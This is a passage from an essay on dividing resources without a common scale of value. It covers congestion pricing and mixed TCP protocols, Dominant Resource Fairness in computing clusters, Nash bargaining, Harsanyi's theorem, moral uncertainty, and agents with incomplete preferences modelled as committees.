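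The last column shows why this division is best. At any prices, the flows' total utility can't exceed the sum of the most each flow could gain after paying for its speed, plus the price of all the capacity. This is because a flow's utility is its gain after paying plus its payment. The gain can't exceed the most the flow could gain at those prices, and the payments together can't exceed the price of all the capacity. The flows reach this limit exactly when each has chosen its best speed and every link with a positive price is full, as in the bottom row.

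The links' rule also lowers the ceiling. If a link raises its price slightly, the ceiling changes by the rise times the link's spare capacity. Spare capacity is negative on an overloaded link, so raising the price there lowers the ceiling, as does cutting the price on an underused link. With concave utilities, meaning that each extra bit of speed is worth less than the one before, there are always prices at which the ceiling equals the total utility of a division that the network can carry. Those prices are the shadow prices of the links' capacity.

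Low and Lapsley prove that the speeds converge to the best division if the utilities are strictly concave, their curvature never falls to zero and the step size is small enough. Longer paths and more flows on the busiest link require smaller steps. In the two-link example, a step size above 3 makes the prices overshoot and never settle. They also offer a proof of convergence for links and flows that update at different times and on out-of-date information. Karbowski (2002), in *Correction to Low and Lapsley's article*, found an error in that proof and proposed a repair.

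Low and Lapsley also built a small prototype on two personal computers, with three flows that started 40 seconds apart. The flows' speeds followed the calculated best division of capacity as flows started and stopped. When they doubled one flow's utility, it got twice as much capacity as each of the others.

### Where is the single scale?

No part of the network computes the total utility or the ceiling. Links don't need any flow's utility function, and flows don't need a count of the other flows. Yet Kelly and colleagues use what they call "the network's implicit objective function" to prove that their version of the system is stable. The function's value moves in only one direction until the system settles, so the prices can't lead the network round in a circle as the dealer led Nadia. In Spurrett's terms, the total utility is an ultimate currency because it describes the pattern of the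 whole network's behaviour. The prices are closer to a proximal currency, but each flow receives only the sum of the prices along its own path.

The scale comes from the formulas that turn prices into speeds. Suppose the long flow's software set its speed to 2 divided by its path price. Each link's price would settle at 2, and all three flows would get a speed of 1/2. The network would maximise a sum in which the long flow's utility counted double. The result would be the same if the long flow kept its old formula and the network sent it half the true price. So the formulas and the prices together determine how much one flow's utility counts against another's, and the links' rule doesn't require equal weights. Low and Lapsley show that, by choosing suitable utilities, designers can obtain almost any division of capacity that fills every link.

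This limits what the example proves about local rates. Every link can set its price independently, and the network still serves one objective. But this works only if the flows' utilities are already in the same unit, which the prices don't supply. If users pay the prices in money, the unit is money, and they have a reason not to claim more capacity than it is worth to them. In Kelly and colleagues' version, users decide how much they are willing to pay and get speeds to match. Low and Lapsley note that the prices may also be only a control signal. In that case, a user could install software that behaved as if their data counted double, and pay nothing extra.

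The weights may also be ones that nobody chose. TCP Reno, an early version of congestion control, increases the number of packets in transit by one in each round trip and halves it after a loss. Engineers were using it before anyone wrote down a utility function for it. Researchers later worked out the function from its behaviour. In Tang's formula, a Reno flow with speed *x* and round-trip time *T* settles where the proportion of lost packets is

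2 / (2 + *x*²*T*²).

If we treat the loss as the price, this is also the value of a little more speed to the flow. When losses are rare, that value is roughly 2/(*x*²*T*²), so doubling the round-trip time divides it by four. In effect, Reno gives a connection to a server twice as far away a quarter of the weight, and that connection ends up with half the speed at the same loss. The weight is a side effect of a rule for adjusting speed, much as the ratio between children and old people was a side effect of Robert's even split.

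### When flows respond to different signals

The ceiling argument holds only if each link has a single price. Reno responds to lost packets, but other protocols (sets of rules for sending) respond to delay. One of them, FAST, slows down as its packets spend longer in queues. Loss and delay both increase as a link gets more congested, but a link with room for a long queue can delay packets much more before losing any than a link with room for only a short one. Reno and FAST therefore in effect face different prices for the same capacity, and the exchange rate between those prices differs from link to link.

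Suppose two flows with logarithmic utility follow the same path over two links. One responds to delay and the other to loss. The loss price equals the delay price at the first link and is three times the delay price at the second. When only the first link is congested, each flow gets half of the link's capacity. When only the second is congested, the loss flow faces three times the price that the delay flow does, so it gets a quarter of the capacity and the delay flow gets three quarters.

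Each division is Pareto-efficient on its own, but the morning's implies equal weights and the evening's implies weights of one to three. Suppose the congested link has the same capacity at both times, the two periods are equally long, and we add up each flow's utility over the day. Both flows would do better if the loss flow had three eighths of the capacity all day and the delay flow five eighths. Each would send as much data as before, but at a steady speed, which gives a higher total when utility is logarithmic. Robert's two hospitals wasted money in the same way.

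If the loss price were three times the delay price at both links, this waste would disappear, and the loss flow would always have a third of the delay flow's weight. Tang proves more generally that the network still maximises one weighted sum when each protocol's prices are a fixed multiple of a common price at every link. The flows can respond to different signals, but the conversion between those signals has to be the same at every link.

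Tang also ran an experiment in which the final division depended on which flows started first. The test network had three links in a row, with capacities of 110, 150 and 110 megabits per second (Mbps). Eight Reno flows crossed all three links. Two FAST flows crossed the first two links, and another two crossed the last two. The middle link's queue could hold 150 packets, and the outer links' queues could hold 800 each. The table gives average total speeds in Mbps over 30 runs for each starting order.

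| | FAST, first and middle links | FAST, middle and last links | Reno, all three links |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAST started first | 52.0 | 61.1 | 26.6 |
| Reno started first | 13.3 | 13.4 | 92.7 |

When the FAST flows start first, they fill the middle link. Its queue is so short that the Reno flows lose many packets when they join, which keeps them slow. When the Reno flows start first, they fill the outer links, where long queues cause enough delay to keep the FAST flows slow. In either case, the flows that start second never speed up enough to move the bottleneck.

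Tang checked this by repeating the experiment with a single protocol. When all the flows used FAST, the order in which they started made almost no difference. When they all used Reno, the flows on the long path got 13.4 Mbps if they started last and 21.4 Mbps if they started first. Tang takes both results as confirming that there is a single equilibrium, a state in which prices and speeds no longer change. Variation between runs doesn't fully explain the 8 Mbps gap with Reno, so real Reno flows don't fit the theory perfectly. But that gap is much smaller than the 66 Mbps gap between the two outcomes with mixed protocols.

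In *Equilibrium of Heterogeneous Congestion Control*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2007) prove that a network with mixed signals has at least one equilibrium under mild assumptions. Roughly, these are that utilities are concave, that all the signals at a link rise together, and that a high enough price reduces any flow to almost nothing. Almost all such networks have a finite, odd number of equilibria, and if there are several, at least one is unstable. The network in the experiment settled in two equilibria, and in *Heterogeneous Congestion Control Protocols* Low marks a third, unstable one between them.

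There is only one equilibrium if the signals are similar enough. This holds if, at each link, the rates at which the different protocols' prices rise with congestion differ by at most a factor of 2^(1/*L*), where *L* is the largest number of links that any flow crosses. For three links this allows a difference of 26 per cent, and for twenty links only 3.5 per cent. Networks that fail the condition may still have a single equilibrium. Tang shows, for example, that several equilibria usually require at least three links.

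When there are several equilibria, who gets what depends partly on the order in which the flows start. Each equilibrium is Pareto-efficient and maximizes total utility under some set of weights, but those weights are derived from the equilibrium, so they can't be used to predict it. Total unweighted utility can also fall far below its maximum. In one of Tang's examples, two flows share a link, and the flow that benefits more from capacity responds to a greatly inflated price. If its utility at any given speed is ten times the other's, the network may achieve only about a tenth of the possible total, even though the allocation is Pareto-efficient.

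A network with more than one equilibrium may also never settle. *Dynamics at the Boundary of Game Theory and Distributed Computing* proves, in a 2015 analysis of a different model of congestion, that such a network can oscillate for ever.

Tang's remedy restores a common price. Each flow slowly compares the price it responds to with a shared measure of congestion along its path, and adjusts the strength of its response until the two match. In the two-flow example, the loss flow would respond only a third as strongly in the evening, and each flow would get half the capacity all day. In simulations that Low reports, Reno and FAST flows with this adjustment divided the capacity the same way regardless of which started first. The flows still use only local information, but convert it into a common unit.

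### Mixed protocols today

Google's protocol BBR sets its sending rate from estimates of the slowest link's capacity and the round-trip time. It often shares links with CUBIC, which, like Reno, responds to packet loss. *TCP BBR Performance over Wi-Fi 6* (2025) compares three versions of BBR competing with CUBIC. The first version often exceeded 7.5 Mbps while CUBIC stayed below 5 Mbps. The second lost bandwidth to CUBIC and sometimes fell below 2 Mbps. With the third, the two protocols alternated, one rising towards 7.5 Mbps while the other fell to 2 or 3 Mbps.

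The study attributes the swings to a feedback loop in which longer queues lengthen the round trip and BBR then slows down, leaving capacity for CUBIC. The swings don't show that the network had several equilibria, but they do show how much the division of capacity can depend on how the two protocols respond to the same queue.

*BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno* (2025) finds that the third version of BBR gets less than its fair share on links with room for long queues. Neither of the two existing models tested in the paper closely predicts this version's speed. Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether it shares more fairly than its predecessors, partly because they used different network conditions.

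Changing how a router manages its queues can make sharing fairer without changing the protocols. Shrestha, Kua and Pokhrel (2025), in *Understanding BBRv3 Performance in AQM-Enabled WiFi Networks*, found that BBR and CUBIC shared a Wi-Fi link more fairly when the router managed its queue actively, especially with FQ-CoDel. FQ-CoDel keeps separate queues for different flows and serves them in turn, so the router can divide the link without a common price.

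### When more speed is not worth less and less

Concave utilities suit a file transfer, for which any extra speed helps but the first bit helps most, but not a video call that is useless below a certain speed. Suppose two calls share a link of capacity 1, and each is worth 1 at a speed of 0.6 or more and nothing below that. A call is worth starting only if the price per unit of speed is below 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Below that price both calls start and the load is 1.2, so the link raises its price. Above it neither call starts and the link is idle, so the link lowers its price, which therefore never settles. The best division would give one call its 0.6 and refuse the other, but both calls face the same price and respond to it in the same way.

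Even without concave utilities, the flows can never get more than the ceiling. But here no price lowers the ceiling below 1.67, and the link can carry only one call, worth 1. Low and Lapsley's proof avoids this gap by assuming strictly concave utilities, which give each flow a single best speed at any price and make that speed change gradually with the price.

If one call were worth 1.2, a price between 1.67 and 2 would admit it and exclude the other. But the link would then have spare capacity of 0.4, so the rule would lower the price until the second call joined. The resulting overload would raise the price again until the second call left. To keep the better division, the network would need a different rule, such as one that refuses new calls when there is no room for them.

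Size helps here, as it did with Robert's budget. A link of capacity 100 has room for 166 such calls. If the calls differ in value and the price changes in small enough steps, only the few calls near the cut-off will keep joining and leaving. Calls that are all worth the same will still join and leave together.

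## A computing cluster shared without comparing its users' needs

The internet's links could serve a single objective only because the flows' utilities were already in the same unit. Often people have no such unit. For example, two research groups may share a computing cluster without knowing how many of one group's simulations are worth one of the other's. Some rules for dividing the cluster don't require this comparison.

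### Equal shares of what each user needs most

Cluster software such as Hadoop used to divide machines into slots, each with a fixed amount of processing power and memory, and then share out the slots. A slot is a crude common unit for resources, and it wastes them when jobs differ. A job that needs a lot of memory and little processing leaves most of its slots' processing power idle. Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues (2011) proposed a replacement in *Dominant Resource Fairness*. A user's *dominant resource* is the one their tasks need most of, as a fraction of the cluster's total. Their rule gives every user the same share of their own dominant resource and runs as many tasks as that allows.

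In the standard example, the cluster has 9 processors (CPUs) and 18 gigabytes (GB) of memory. Call the two users Amara and Ben. Each of Amara's tasks needs 1 CPU and 4 GB, or 1/9 of the CPUs and 2/9 of the memory, so her dominant resource is memory. Each of Ben's needs 3 CPUs and 1 GB, or 1/3 of the CPUs and 1/18 of the memory, so his is CPUs. If Amara runs *y* tasks and Ben runs *z*, the rule requires

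2*y*/9 = *z*/3, with *y* + 3*z* ≤ 9 and 4*y* + *z* ≤ 18.

The equation gives *y* = 1.5*z*. The CPUs run out at *z* = 2, before the memory does, so Amara runs 3 tasks and Ben runs 2. She holds 12 of the 18 GB and he holds 6 of the 9 CPUs, two thirds in each case. Four gigabytes stay idle, but neither user can use them without another CPU. Instead of solving the equation, a scheduler can start a task for the user with the smallest dominant share whenever there is room.

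Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, list four properties that Ghodsi and colleagues established for the rule:

- The division is Pareto-efficient.
- Every user does at least as well as with an equal part of every resource. Half the cluster would let Amara run 2.25 tasks and Ben 1.5.
- No user would rather have another user's allocation. With Ben's, Amara could run only half a task.
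- No user can gain by misreporting what their tasks need.

Administrators have reason to care about the last property. Ghodsi and colleagues' presentation *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)* describes a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who kept them busy enough. Some users then ran pointless loops to make their machines look busy.

The proofs assume that each user needs resources in fixed proportions, and that a fraction of a task is worth that fraction of a whole one. Without the second assumption, no rule can always be both efficient and free of envy. If two users share a cluster with room for only one task, the user whose task doesn't run will envy the other. Parkes and colleagues offer a rule for indivisible tasks that is efficient, gives everyone at least the value of an equal split, and limits envy to a single task's worth of resources. But users can sometimes gain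 by misreporting their needs, and Parkes and colleagues show that no rule with these properties can prevent this.

None of the four properties involves comparing Amara's satisfaction with Ben's. An observer could still infer from the division that each of Ben's tasks counts as much as three of Amara's, because taking one task from Ben would free enough CPUs for three of hers. But this ratio is just the ratio of CPUs that their tasks use, and weighting the tasks by it could not have picked out the division. Three tasks for Amara and two for Ben score 3 + 3 × 2 = 9, and so do no tasks for Amara and three for Ben.

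The rule does compare fractions of the cluster, which can have odd results. Suppose the administrators double the memory to 36 GB. Each of Amara's tasks now needs only 1/9 of the memory, and equal dominant shares give her 4.5 tasks and Ben 1.5. Ben loses a quarter of his work because the cluster gained memory, even though 4 GB were already idle. The equal-split guarantee alone forces the result here, since half the larger cluster would let Amara run exactly 4.5 tasks and Ben 1.5. Ghodsi and colleagues note that no efficient rule with their version of the guarantee can always prevent such losses.

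Ignoring how much each user benefits also lowers the total benefit. Suppose we measure a user's benefit by the share of their dominant resource they can use, and that out of a hundred users, one needs only CPUs, one needs only memory, and the rest need equal shares of both. The rule gives everyone 1/99, for a total of about 1.01. Giving all the CPUs to the first user and all the memory to the second would bring the total to 2. With *m* kinds of resource, the total can fall to roughly 1/*m* of the maximum. Parkes and colleagues prove that this can happen under any rule that guarantees each user the value of an equal split, prevents envy, or gives users no reason to lie about their needs. But calling this a loss means adding up different users' benefits, which requires the common unit that the rule was meant to avoid.

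### Multiplying gains instead of adding them

The mathematician John Nash proposed a more general rule in 1950. Each party has a *fallback*, which is what it gets if they reach no agreement. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the option with the largest product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks. If *a* and *b* are the parties' utilities and *d*ₐ and *d*ᵦ are their fallbacks, it maximises

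(*a* − *d*ₐ)(*b* − *d*ᵦ).

Changing one party's units doesn't change which option is best. If we replace *b* with *kb* + *c*, where *k* is positive, the fallback becomes *kd*ᵦ + *c* and the party's gain becomes *k*(*b* − *d*ᵦ). Every option's product is therefore multiplied by the same *k*.

The rule therefore requires each party to compare its own gains, but nobody has to compare one party's gains with another's. The flows with logarithmic utility already share the internet's capacity this way, because the speeds that maximize the sum of their logarithms also maximize their product. The table applies this rule and two others to the cluster with 18 GB.

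| Rule | Amara's tasks | Ben's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal dominant shares | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Largest product of gains, fallback of no tasks | 4.09 | 1.64 |
| Largest product of gains, fallback of half the cluster each | 3.38 | 1.88 |
| Equal totals when each user's shares of CPUs and memory are added | 2.52 | 2.16 |

All four divisions are Pareto-efficient, and none requires a rate between Amara's tasks and Ben's, so a division can be efficient and well defined without a prior common scale. But something else has to take the scale's place. In the two middle rows it is the fallback, and changing it moves almost a quarter of a task to Ben. The fallback is a matter of fact if Amara and Ben each brought half the machines and could withdraw them, but if someone else owns the cluster, setting it requires deciding what each of them is entitled to.

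The method in the last row, which Ghodsi and colleagues call asset fairness, treats one per cent of the CPUs as equal in value to one per cent of the memory. On a cluster with 70 CPUs and 70 GB, this can leave a user with 30 of each, when an equal split would give them 35 of each. Using a common currency for the resources can therefore leave a user worse off than an equal split, which needs no such currency.

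If the fallback is no tasks, the product rule gives the same result as a market in which each user starts with half of everything and trades at prices that balance supply and demand. Ghodsi and colleagues reject this market because users can manipulate it. If Ben claims that his tasks need 2 GB each instead of 1, he gets 1.8 tasks instead of 1.64. With equal dominant shares, he would get two tasks whether he lied or not. *Enhanced Cluster Computing Performance* (2014) still prefers the product rule, which it calls proportional fairness, and judges it about as easy to compute as the dominant-share rule. The paper notes that a scheduler can apply either rule by always serving the most deprived job, with "deprived" defined differently for each.

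### One machine for two days

Suppose Amara and Ben share a single machine. On the first day it is worth 10 to Amara and 1 to Ben, and on the second day it is worth 1 to Amara and 10 to Ben, each in their own units. The value of a share of the machine is proportional to its size, and if they don't reach an agreement, both get nothing.

If they bargain each morning, they split the machine evenly on both days. When Amara gets a fraction *s* of it on the first day, the product of their gains is 10*s*(1 − *s*), which is largest when *s* is a half. The same is true on the second day with the roles reversed. Each gets 5 + 0.5 = 5.5 over the two days.

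If they bargain once over both days, Amara takes the machine on the first day and Ben on the second. Each gets 10, so the product of their gains is 100 instead of 30.25.

Bargaining daily is wasteful for the same reason that it needs no common units. On the first day, Amara's gain of 10 counts for no more than Ben's gain of 1, because the rule would give the same answer if her units were ten times larger. Ignoring the size of her units is reasonable when comparing Amara with Ben, but it also discards the fact that the first day matters ten times as much to Amara as the second, which she can tell without comparing herself with anyone.

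Fixed weights keep this information. Suppose one of Ben's units counts for *w* of Amara's. The machine then goes to Amara on the first day if *w* is less than 10, and to Ben on the second if *w* is more than 1/10. Any ratio *w* between 1/10 and 10 therefore gives each of them 10 units. Bargaining daily corresponds to using a ratio of 10 on the first day and 1/10 on the second, which wastes machine time just as using different ratios at Robert's two hospitals wasted money.

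Efficiency requires a constant ratio here too, but doesn't determine which one. A ratio of 20 would give Ben the machine on both days, which is also efficient. If Ben multiplied all his numbers by a hundred, the ratios that give each of them a day would run from 1/1,000 to 1/10, and the plan would be the same.

Amara and Ben can also reach this plan without weights. If each owns half the machine on both days, Amara can trade her half of the second day for Ben's half of the first. They exchange machine-hours one for one, and nobody has to compare their needs. Machine time is their common currency, but its exchange rate doesn't measure whose work matters more.

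All of this requires them to know on the first day what will happen on the second. In *Stateful DRF*, Sadok, Campista and Costa address a related problem in clusters. They point out that equal dominant shares are fair only at a single moment, and propose taking past allocations into account to make sharing fair in the long run. Users still can't gain by misreporting their demands. But a record of past use can't replace Amara's knowledge of which day she needs more, since two users with identical records may have had very different stakes.

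If Amara and Ben bargain once, they can leave the rest to a scheduler with fixed weights. Near the Nash solution, a small change to the plan raises the product of their gains if the changes in their gains, each divided by that party's total gain, add up to more than zero. Each party's weight is therefore one over its total gain. Here both gains are 10, so the scheduler can count their units equally and reach the agreed plan by giving each day to whoever values it more.

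### Harsanyi's argument for fixed weights

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that three premises together commit a group to fixed weights:

- Each member ranks gambles by *expected utility*, which means that every outcome has a number and the member prefers the gamble with the higher average.
- The group ranks gambles by expected utility too.
- If every member is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group.

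The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, plus a constant. If the group also sides with any member whom no other member opposes, all the weights are positive.

The group's utility depends only on its members' utilities, by the third premise. Each member's utility for a coin toss between two options is the average of their utilities for those options, and by the second premise the same is true of the group. A function that always preserves averages has a constant slope with respect to each member's utility, and these slopes are the weights.

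Since the weights never change, such a group can't waste machine time as Amara and Ben did by bargaining daily. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Doubling Ben's numbers would halve his weight, so the theorem doesn't compare his needs with Amara's. It shows only that a group that satisfies the premises behaves as if it had compared them.

People who prefer bargaining usually reject the second premise. Suppose the machine is available for one day, can't be divided and is worth 1 to each of the two users. Giving it to either user makes the product of their gains 0, while tossing a coin gives each an expected gain of 1/2 and a product of 1/4. A group that follows Nash's rule therefore prefers the toss to both of its possible outcomes. An expected-utility maximiser never does this, because an average can't be higher than both of the numbers being averaged. The group violates the axiom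 of *independence*, under which mixing the same third prospect into two gambles must not change which is better.

Garrabrant's *Geometric Rationality* (2022) defends a family of methods that includes Nash bargaining and Kelly betting, a rule for choosing the size of bets. These methods tend to maximise a geometric average, which is calculated by raising each value to the power of its probability or weight and multiplying the results. In Garrabrant's main example against independence, a married couple are deciding where to live. She prefers Atlanta, but his preference for Boston is stronger, so they would choose Boston. However, there is an 80 per cent chance that he will get a job offer in California, which would be far better for him than Boston and about as good for her. They decide to move to California if he gets the offer and to Atlanta if he doesn't. My numbers below produce this pattern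 with a fallback of 0.

| Plan | Value to her | Value to him | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Boston | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 4.2 | 16.2 | 68.0 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 4 | 16.8 | 67.2 |

The chance of California is the same in the last two plans, so by the independence axiom it should not affect the choice between Atlanta and Boston. The couple let it affect their choice because they want to be fair. He gets most of the benefit if the offer comes, so she should have her way if it doesn't. They treat two possible futures the way Amara and Ben treated two days.

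An obvious objection is that someone could exploit them. Once the offer has fallen through, they would choose Boston if they started afresh, so they might pay to switch. Garrabrant replies that they won't start afresh, but will keep to the plan because it was fair when they made it. This answers the objection only if whichever of them was unlucky can be held to the plan. Like the owner who loses Critch's bet about the cake, he will want to renegotiate. If they could compensate each other in money at a steady rate, they would do better to choose whichever city was worth more in total and settle the difference with a payment.

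I think the couple differ less from Harsanyi's group than they seem. Under their best plan her gain is 4.2 and his is 16.2, so one of his units counts for about 0.26 (4.2/16.2) of hers. At that fixed rate, Atlanta scores 5 + 0.26 = 5.26 and Boston scores 4 + 1.04 = 5.04. Someone who saw them carry out the plan would take them for a group with constant weights. The difference appears only if their prospects change before they settle on a plan. Without the chance of California, the couple would count their units equally and choose Boston, while a Harsanyi group with a rate of 0.26 would still choose Atlanta. So a single bargain produces one scale for everything it covers, but that scale depends on the prospects being bargained over.

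*Is "VNM-agent" one of several options* suggests that an economy may work the same way, and credits the idea to Garrabrant. People who care a lot about some event spend money preparing for it. If it doesn't happen, they have less money and so less influence on what the economy produces. The economy's preferences in that case therefore depend on how likely the event was.

### When the parties are moral theories

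A single person can face the same problem when unsure which moral theory is true, because there may be no exchange rate between the units in which different theories measure value. The most popular approach is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which is the sum of each theory's value for an option multiplied by the probability that the theory is true. This requires exchange rates between the theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, consider treating the theories as parties to a Nash bargain instead, with each theory's gain raised to the power of its probability. Rescaling a theory's values still doesn't change the result, and neither does splitting the theory into two identical copies that share its probability.

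One attraction of bargaining is that it favours compromises. Suppose one option is worth 1 to the first theory and 0 to the second, another is worth 0 and 1, and a third is worth 0.7 to both. If the fallback is worth 0 to both, the rule selects the third option whenever each theory's probability is between 0.3 and 0.7.

However, moral theories that bargain over one decision at a time lose out, as Amara and Ben did. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. She gives equal probability to a utilitarian theory and to common-sense morality. The utilitarian theory slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours reducing the risk, while common-sense morality strongly opposes killing and slightly favours helping the homeless. If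 the theories bargain over each choice separately, she settles each with a coin toss, which on Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's numbers is worth 0 on average to each theory. If they bargain over both choices together, she lets the two die and gives the money to reduce the risk of extinction, which is worth 9 to each.

Jenny could avoid such losses altogether only by bargaining over every choice she will ever face, which is impractical. Maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids the problem as long as each theory values the two choices independently. Jenny could get the rates this method needs by scaling the theories so that their values have the same spread. She would have to do this once, over a wide range of options, because rescaling the theories for each choice would make their stakes look equal every time.

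Bargaining between theories also lacks a natural fallback. Partners who fail to agree go their separate ways, but nothing in particular happens to Jenny's theories if they "fail to agree". She has to choose a fallback, and her choice affects the result. An agent dividing resources among its own subgoals has the same problem.

Fixed rates can also let a theory with enormous stakes dominate decisions. About ten quintillion insects are alive at any time. Someone who thinks it very unlikely that insects can suffer may still find that helping them has the highest expected value, and spend nearly all her time and money on it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that bargaining resists this better, though with some fallbacks it gives the same result. They don't take a position on whether the result is wrong. In 2019 they tentatively judged bargaining inferior to the best version of expected choiceworthiness,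 but they leave the question open in the abstract of the paper they published in 2024.

Another proposal, in Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022), is to divide a person's resources among imagined agents, one for each moral theory, in proportion to the theory's probability. The agents then bargain over how to use the resources. The Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* considers a donor who gives 60 per cent probability to a theory that favours global health charities, and so might give them 60 per cent of her donations. The agents can trade across decisions, as Amara and Ben did when each owned half the machine. An agent's starting budget does not depend on how much is at stake according to its theory. If the donor gave 1 per cent probability to a theory on which insects matter most, its agent would start with 1 per cent of her money, however many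 insects there are.

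## A committee in which every member has a veto: ranges instead of exact rates

Amara and Ben shared a cluster without an exchange rate between their needs. A single agent can also lack an exact rate between two things it wants. Suppose Nadia, who runs the university laboratory, is sure that a GPU-hour is worth at least one staff-hour and at most three, but can't narrow it down further. She therefore gives up at most one staff-hour to get a GPU-hour, and gives up a GPU-hour only for three staff-hours or more. If the rate offered is between those two, she keeps what she has.

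Nadia's preferences are incomplete. She has no preference between 10 GPU-hours and 20 staff-hours, and still has none with 21 staff-hours. In *The shape of incomplete preferences*, Nau shows that if we drop completeness from a standard set of axioms, the agent has a convex set of expected utilities instead of just one. For Nadia, convexity means that if two rates are acceptable, so is every rate between them.

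Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, models agents like this as committees. Each member maximises its own utility, and the committee accepts a trade only if no member loses. Nadia's committee needs two members: Low, who values a GPU-hour at one staff-hour, and High, who values it at three. A trade that is acceptable to both is also acceptable at every rate in between.

Wentworth argues that a committee can represent any preferences over finitely many options as long as the preferences don't form a cycle. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension of the preferences. His example is someone who prefers pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain cheese, prefers both toppings together to either alone, and won't swap either topping for the other. Two members are enough, one who cares only about pepperoni and one who cares only about mushrooms.

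A money pump can't work on Nadia, because it would lower both Low's total and High's total. Every trade she accepts leaves each total at least as high as before, so no series of trades can lower either. Her range protects her in the same way as the margins she once asked for on every trade.

The drawback of this protection is that her choices depend on what she already has. If she starts with 10 GPU-hours, she won't trade them for 20 staff-hours. If she starts with the 20 staff-hours, she won't make the opposite trade. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would accept either trade. People often behave like Nadia, asking more for something they own than they would pay to get it. *Choices without preferences* (2025), published in *Psychological Review*, explains this "endowment effect" as a rational response to incomplete preferences.

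Wentworth's main example is a financial market. A market's response to an offer depends on which traders hold the wealth, even when prices are the same, and traders won't give each other wealth for nothing. He concluded in 2019 that a market can lack a utility function and still be impossible to exploit.

### What the vetoes cost

Suppose a dealer makes Nadia two offers. He will buy two GPU-hours from her for five staff-hours, and he will sell her two GPU-hours for three staff-hours. The last two columns of the table give each member's gain or loss in staff-hours.

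| | GPU-hours | Staff-hours | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First offer | −2 | +5 | +3 | −1 |
| Second offer | +2 | −3 | −1 | +3 |
| Both | 0 | +2 | +2 | +2 |

High vetoes the first offer and Low vetoes the second. Nadia keeps what she has and misses two free staff-hours.

If she had added up the members' gains with fixed weights, *a* for Low's and *b* for High's, the first offer would have been worth 3*a* − *b* and the second 3*b* − *a*. She would have accepted both if the ratio of the weights was between 1/3 and 3, which corresponds to valuing a GPU-hour at between 1.5 and 2.5 staff-hours. At a rate of 2.8 she would have accepted only the second offer, but she would then have two more GPU-hours, so her result would not be dominated. Any single rate avoids a dominated result here, but the committee does not, even though it avoids every pump.

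Nate Soares, a researcher on AI alignment, pressed this point against Wentworth. In Soares's *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023), the two agree that an agent nobody can pump may still pass up certain gains. They disagree about whether capable agents would accept that. In one example, two traders receive two offers. The first offer takes a pepper from one trader and gives the other two mushrooms. The second gives the first trader three peppers and takes two mushrooms from the other. Each offer leaves one trader worse off, and that trader vetoes it. If they accepted both offers and the first trader gave the second a pepper, each would gain one pepper overall. Soares expects traders who want more peppers to find a way to make such side payments.

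He thinks they could manage even without side payments. Suppose two traders will receive one of two equally likely offers. One gives the first trader $1,000,000 and costs the second $1, and the other does the reverse. Both traders would gain on average by agreeing beforehand to accept whichever offer comes. Low and High could make the same agreement if only one of Nadia's two offers were coming, with each equally likely, because the agreement would be worth +1 on average to each of them.

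That agreement is more controversial than accepting both offers when both are certain to come. Nadia would be choosing a gamble over what she has, although she prefers neither possible result to what she has. This violates Negative Dominance, the principle that an agent who prefers one gamble to another must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proves that an agent with incomplete preferences over a rich enough set of options can't satisfy both this principle and the independence axiom. He suggests exploring theories that give up independence. If Nadia followed him, she would refuse to commit to accepting whichever offer came, but could still accept both when both were certain, because that involves no gamble.

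### Completing the preferences by contract

Soares convinced Wentworth that the committee would not last. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) imagine that John and David share a pizza and can swap it when someone offers another. Both like sausage most and cheese least. In between, John ranks pepperoni first, then mushroom, then anchovy, while David ranks anchovy first, then pepperoni, then mushroom. If they have mushroom and are offered anchovy, John vetoes the swap. If they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni, David vetoes it. So if they can get pepperoni only by trading anchovy for it, they can stay stuck with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni.

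They can sign a contract in which John gives up the first veto and David gives up the second. Together they then rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, so their joint preferences are complete.

Such a contract may be a bad deal for one side if the two kinds of swap come up at different rates. Suppose Nadia gets the first kind of offer 90 times a year and the second only 10 times. If she accepted every offer, Low would gain 260 and High would lose 60, so High wouldn't sign. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by drawing lots at the signing. With probability 1/9, Nadia accepts both kinds of offer from then on, and otherwise she accepts only the second kind. On average, she sells GPU-hours as often as she buys them and gains 20 staff-hours a year, which are worth 20 to each member.

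A single exchange rate will fit her trades whichever way the draw goes. For example, a rate of 2 fits if she accepts both kinds of offer, and 2.8 fits if she accepts only the second. She could also avoid the draw by valuing a GPU-hour at exactly 2.5 staff-hours, because she would then be indifferent to offers of the first kind and could accept one in nine of them.

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that preferences with gaps like these are unstable. Whenever a contract would help every member, the members have a reason to sign it, and they stop signing contracts only when the committee acts like a single utility maximiser. This seems to support the common-currency argument in a way the pump could not, by giving an agent with a range of rates a reason to settle on one.

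How far the range has to shrink depends on the offers, though. To gain from her two offers, Nadia only needs to commit to buying GPU-hours at 1.5 staff-hours and selling them at 2.5. She doesn't have to settle on a rate between those figures. If she might also get offers to buy at 1.9 and sell at 2.1, the members have a reason to narrow the range again. It shrinks to a single rate only if offers may come at every rate within it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge in a comment that their argument doesn't cover trades that have no chance of being offered.

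Wentworth and Lorell list other gaps as well. The members have to agree about which offers are likely, or they may not find a contract that attracts them all. Oddly, the members also ignore the future whenever they vote on a swap, yet think about it carefully when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell think this makes most sense when the planning happens outside the agent, for example when a designer or evolution shapes the preferences of an agent that will later trade without looking ahead.

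### Planning instead of vetoing

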